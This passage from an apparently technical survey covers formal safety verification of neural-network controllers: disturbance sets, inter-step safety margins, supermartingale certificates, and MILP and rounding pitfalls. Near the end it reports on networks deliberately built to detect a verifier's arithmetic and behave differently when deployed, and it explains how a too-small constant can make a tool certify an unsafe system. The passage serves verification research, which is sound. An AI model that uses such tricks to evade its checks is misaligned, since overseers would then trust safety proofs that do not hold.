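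The disturbance set has to be chosen empirically, but measurements show only the largest error so far, and the proof needs a bound on all future errors. Bacci trains agents with disturbances drawn at random from certain sets, and the proof later covers every disturbance in those sets. However, the printed equations of motion for his three benchmarks contain no disturbance. The experiments vary only the sensor error, which by itself reduced the number of cruise-control proofs from 20 to 5. They therefore give no direct evidence of how much error in the equations of motion the method can tolerate.

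### Between two decisions

Bacci's proofs check the state only when the agent makes a decision, and he lists continuous time as a possible extension. A system can be safe at two consecutive checks and unsafe in between. Suppose a car is closing on the one ahead at 0.05 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s². The gap shrinks by 1.25 mm in the first 0.05 seconds and then grows back, so it is the same at two checks 0.1 seconds apart.

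If the relative acceleration is at most a and a step lasts T seconds, the gap between two checks can dip at most aT²/8 below the smaller of the two checked values. A proof that the gap exceeds this amount at every check therefore also shows that it stays positive between checks. For the cruise control, this amount is 1.25 mm, but with one decision per second it would be 12.5 cm.

An obstacle needs a larger safety margin if the system could pass through it between checks. A robot that moves at up to 10 m/s and decides ten times a second is always within 0.5 m of a checked position, so enlarging each obstacle by 0.5 m is enough. For the head-on aircraft in the earlier example, the same calculation gives 1,200 feet, more than twice the horizontal collision distance, so many safe encounters would look unsafe. Reachability tools and ReachECO avoid this by computing a region that contains all possible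 motion during each step.

### Why a small constant risk is not enough

Some disturbances have no upper limit. Normally distributed noise, for example, can take any value, although large ones are rare. If a system fails with probability p at each step, independently of earlier steps, it survives n steps with probability

    (1 − p)^n

If an agent has an independent probability p = 0.0001 of failing at each step, its probability of staying safe is 99% after 100 steps, 90% after 1,000 and 37% after 10,000. For any fixed p above zero, the probability of staying safe tends to zero as the number of steps grows. Unbounded safety therefore requires noise that cannot push the system out of an invariant, or a risk that shrinks quickly enough. For example, if the risk is 1% at the first step and halves at each later step, the total never exceeds 2%.

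Randomness can come from the agent itself, because many reinforcement learning algorithms train policies that sample each action from a probability distribution. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, computed exact probabilities for such policies in small games with finitely many states. In a version of Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall and must avoid falling objects. The probability of ever being hit was 0 when the agent always took its most likely action, but 1 when the same network sampled its actions. A safety proof for an agent that always takes its most likely action therefore does not carry over to one that samples.

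### Cutting off the noise

Lechner and colleagues studied Bayesian neural networks, which draw their weights at random, usually from normal distributions. Because any weight is possible, the network can take almost any action, so it is generally unsafe over unbounded time. They therefore accept only weights within ε of their means and prove safety for every network in that range.

The proof needs an encoding for networks with uncertain weights. After the first layer, each input x is a ReLU output, so it is at least zero. If a weight lies within ε of its mean m, its product with x lies between (m − ε)x and (m + ε)x. Both bounds are linear in x, so a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can include them. Inputs to the first layer may be negative, so the encoding splits each into a positive and a negative part.

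A second, deterministic network represents the invariant and is trained with the learn-and-check loop from the section on barrier certificates. The table shows the largest range of weights for which the loop succeeded, in multiples of their standard deviation σ.

| System | Random weights | Proved range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | After the first layer | 2σ | 760 s |
| Unstable linear system | All layers | 0.5σ | 96 s |
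| Pendulum | After the first layer | 2σ | 40 s |
| Pendulum | All layers | 1.5σ | 877 s |
| Collision avoidance | After the first layer | 2σ | 154 s |
| Collision avoidance | All layers | 1.5σ | 225 s |

These runs began with random states that short simulations had labelled as safe or unsafe. Without such labels, the search found no invariant for collision avoidance. The published algorithm returns "Unsafe" when it runs out of time, but this means only that it found no invariant.

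A normally distributed weight falls within 2σ of its mean about 95% of the time and within 0.5σ about 38% of the time. In a network with 1,000 random weights, a single draw would almost never put all of them within 2σ. But if the weights are drawn independently, only those that fall outside need to be redrawn. The resulting policy is safe in the model, though it loses some of the trained policy's range of behaviour.

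### Bounding the total risk

If the noise can cause a failure, a supermartingale certificate can bound the probability that this ever happens. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value, like a gambler's money in a casino. For safety, the certificate is a function B of the state with three properties:

    everywhere:           B(x) ≥ 0
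    in bad states:        B(x) ≥ 1
    in all other states:  the average of B(x′) is at most B(x)

By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 2 cents and cannot go into debt reaches one dollar with probability at most 2% if no bet favours the gambler. By the same inequality, a system that starts in state x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀).

Suppose that at each step a car's safety margin grows by 1 cm with probability 0.6 and shrinks by 1 cm with probability 0.4, and that the car crashes when the margin reaches zero. For a margin of m centimetres, let B = (2/3)^m. The average next value is

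    0.6 · (2/3)^(m+1) + 0.4 · (2/3)^(m−1)  =  (2/3)^m

so B meets the conditions. From a margin of 10 cm, the car survives forever with probability at least 1 − (2/3)^10, or 98.3%.

This works because the margin tends to grow, which makes a crash less and less likely. If the agent never let the margin exceed 10 cm, ten losses in a row would always cause a crash. The probability of this in any given ten steps is 0.4^10, or about 0.0001, so the car would eventually crash. Rewarding an agent for staying close to the car in front can therefore rule out any useful bound over infinite time. In general, a system confined to a bounded region can have a positive chance of staying safe forever only if it can reach an invariant that the noise cannot push it out of.

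### Certificates for noisy sensors

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, combine worst-case and probabilistic verification for agents with random sensor errors. They first look for a barrier certificate that holds for every possible error. If this fails, they look for a supermartingale that gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for unbounded time. If that bound is too low, they bound the risk over a finite number of steps.

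The experiments covered four systems, with errors spread evenly between −r and r. Tora and B1 are standard benchmarks for verification tools. The value k is the number of consecutive steps used in the k-induction.

| System | Largest r proved safe | k | Next r tested | Failures in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.01 | 2 | 0.03 | 207 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 675 |
| Tora | 0.02 | 2 | 0.04 | 1,113 |
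| B1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 43 |

At every noise level tested, either the proof succeeded or the simulations found failures. With k = 1, the search had failed for the cart-pole at 0.01 and for Tora at 0.02, but it succeeded in both cases when it looked two steps ahead.

The supermartingale condition also has a k-step version. It requires B not to rise on average over k steps and allows it to rise by up to c in a single step. Ville's inequality then applies separately to steps 0, k, 2k and so on, to steps 1, k + 1, 2k + 1 and so on, and to each of the other sequences. Adding up the k risks gives a safety probability of at least

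    1 − k·B(x₀) − k(k − 1)c/2

With k = 2, training and checking took about 25% less time on average, but the bounds were looser. As the noise grew, the infinite-horizon bounds approached zero. The published curves are averages over 10,000 starting states, so an individual starting state may have a much worse bound than the average.

One of the finite-horizon formulas is wrong as printed. It assumes that the average next value of B is at most B/α + β, and it gives the probability of staying safe for T steps as at least

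    1 − αβ/(α − 1) + (αβ/(α − 1) − B(x₀))·α^(−T)

If a system fails with probability 0.1 at every step, and B is 0 in safe states and 1 in bad ones, the conditions hold with α = 2 and β = 0.1. For ten steps, the formula gives a safety probability of at least 80%, but the true value is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The error arises because the formula subtracts from one a bound on the average of B at step T, and this bound leaves out failures at earlier steps. The formula is valid when α is below 1 and β is not negative. The published bounds agree with the simulations, so the experiments may have used values in this range, but anyone reusing the formula should check that theirs are too. The simpler linear bound, 1 − B(x₀) − cT when B may rise by at most c per step on average, does not have this problem.

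### Reaching a goal despite noise

Many tasks end at a goal, so the risk only has to stay low until the agent reaches it. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses a certificate V that is at most 1 at the start, at least λ in bad states, and falls by a fixed amount on average at each step until the system reaches the goal. By Ville's inequality, the probability of reaching a bad state first is at most 1/λ. With λ = 50, the agent reaches the goal safely with probability at least 98%.

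One method splits a long task, such as crossing a building with nine rooms, into shorter stages and trains a policy and a certificate for each. The stages' guaranteed probabilities multiply, so five stages at 98% each give only about 90% overall. The method therefore proves a tighter bound for each stage, which lets longer chains meet a required probability.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains certificates and controllers for continuous-time systems with random noise. In this setting, the average change of V also depends on V's second derivative. A ReLU network has no second derivative at its kinks, so the certificate needs smoother units. Claims that such systems stay safe with probability 1 need particular care. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan whose title states that the almost-sure guarantees of one family of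 barrier functions "do not hold".

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) checks certificates while the system runs. It tests monitors on 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates, each under a reference setting and three strengths of disturbance. The monitors bet against the certificate and raise an alarm when their "wealth" reaches 20. A monitor that starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against a valid certificate reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, so an alarm is evidence that the real noise differs from the model.

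### Probabilities over a fixed number of steps

Bacci's finite-horizon bounds for faulty actuators assume that each action is carried out twice with probability 0.2. Computing the bounds over seven steps took about 50 minutes for a pendulum and about 30 minutes for a cart-pole, and longer horizons timed out. The bound was close to zero for most of the cart-pole's starting region but reached 33% in a few parts.

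Bacci considers an invariant very unlikely for agents that choose their actions at random, because every action has some chance of occurring in every state. In the cruise control, an invariant would have to hold even for a car that accelerates at every step.

Bacci's thesis also shows why the fixed-point test for deterministic agents does not transfer easily to probabilities. In a bouncing-ball task over 20 steps, he merged new sets of states into earlier ones that contained them. This cut the number of rectangles from 18,890 to 1,727 and the time from 91 minutes to 30, but it raised the bound on the probability of failure from 0.6% to 63%, because each merged set takes on the worst case of the larger one. With octagons instead of rectangles, the bound was zero with or without merging.

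### A constant that can hide a crash

The remaining errors arise in computing the proof. One source is the constant M in the big-M encoding, which Bacci allows to be "found empirically". The constraints exclude every state in which some unit's input exceeds M. An experiment gives only the largest input that occurred during it, so an M chosen this way may be too small and exclude states that the proof should cover.

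If M is too small, the tool can report that an unsafe system is safe. For example, the flawed cruise control that switches at d = 3v + 1 can crash at step 51. At the start, the input of its first unit, d − 3v − 1, lies between 15 and 20. If M is 10, the constraints have no solution, because q = 0 requires the unit's output to equal its input without exceeding 10, and q = 1 requires the input to be zero or negative. The solver therefore finds that the network can neither accelerate nor brake, so the set of next states is empty. Since the empty set is contained in every set, the fixed-point test succeeds after one step and the tool reports "safe".

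A program can detect this case, because a network always chooses some action. But with M = 17, the encoding would drop only the starting gaps above 42 m, and the solver would still find solutions for the rest. The reliable method is to bound each unit by interval arithmetic over the current set of states and use that bound as M. This requires bounded inputs, as Lechner and colleagues state. For unbounded inputs, they suggest solvers based on Reluplex, which do not need M but generally scale less well.

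A very large M causes a different problem because solvers treat numbers very close to zero as zero. If q can be 0.00001 and M is a million, a unit's output can exceed its input by 10. This only enlarges the guard, so the analysis becomes less precise but remains sound.

Solvers also usually stop when the value of their best solution is close to the proven upper bound on the maximum. The true maximum may be slightly above that value, so a sound polyhedron has to use the upper bound.

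### Rounding in the verifier and in the agent

Computers store most numbers in floating point, a format with limited precision, and round after each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so subtracting 100 million afterward leaves 0. Subtracting before adding gives 1.

A verifier that ignores rounding can certify a false claim. Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents efficient techniques for finding concrete cases where two verifiers do this. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed interval always contains the exact result.

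Outward rounding makes the verifier's bounds correct for a network that computes with exact numbers, but the deployed network also rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even interval analysis does not guarantee the behaviour of the deployed network. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently depending on it, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A sum like the one above could serve as a detector, since it returns 0 or 1 depending on the order of addition.

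These networks were designed to deceive, so the result does not show how often ordinary training produces such faults. The result matters most when a network comes from an untrusted supplier or runs on hardware that may add numbers in a different order each time.

For an agent that picks the highest score, rounding changes the action only where two scores are nearly equal. A proof can allow for this by including in each action's guard the states where its score is within some η of the best. In the simplified cruise control, moving the switching line by a millimetre would reduce the margin by a millimetre, which is easily small enough for the invariant to still hold. Proving a value for η is difficult. For a sum of 64 terms no larger than 1, a standard bound on the 32-bit rounding error is about 0.00024 for any order of summation, but later layers can amplify such errors. Szász and colleagues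 argue that guarantees for the deployed network are significantly harder to compute.

Proof checking removes the need to trust the solver. The solver records why each case is impossible, and a much simpler program checks the record with exact fractions. For example, at a speed of 7.9 m/s, the network accelerates only if d ≥ 40.5. If the current set has d ≤ 40.2, combining the two inequalities gives 0.3 ≤ 0, which is false. A MILP proof consists of many such cases, one for each branch of the search. The check catches errors in the solver's arithmetic but not a wrong constraint, such as one with too small an M.

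Controllers that compute only with bits or whole numbers avoid the mismatch between the verified and the deployed network. Kresse and Lampert's lookup-table circuits give the same output on any correctly working chip, because they compare, look up and count without rounding. The verifier must still round outward when it computes how the physical system moves.
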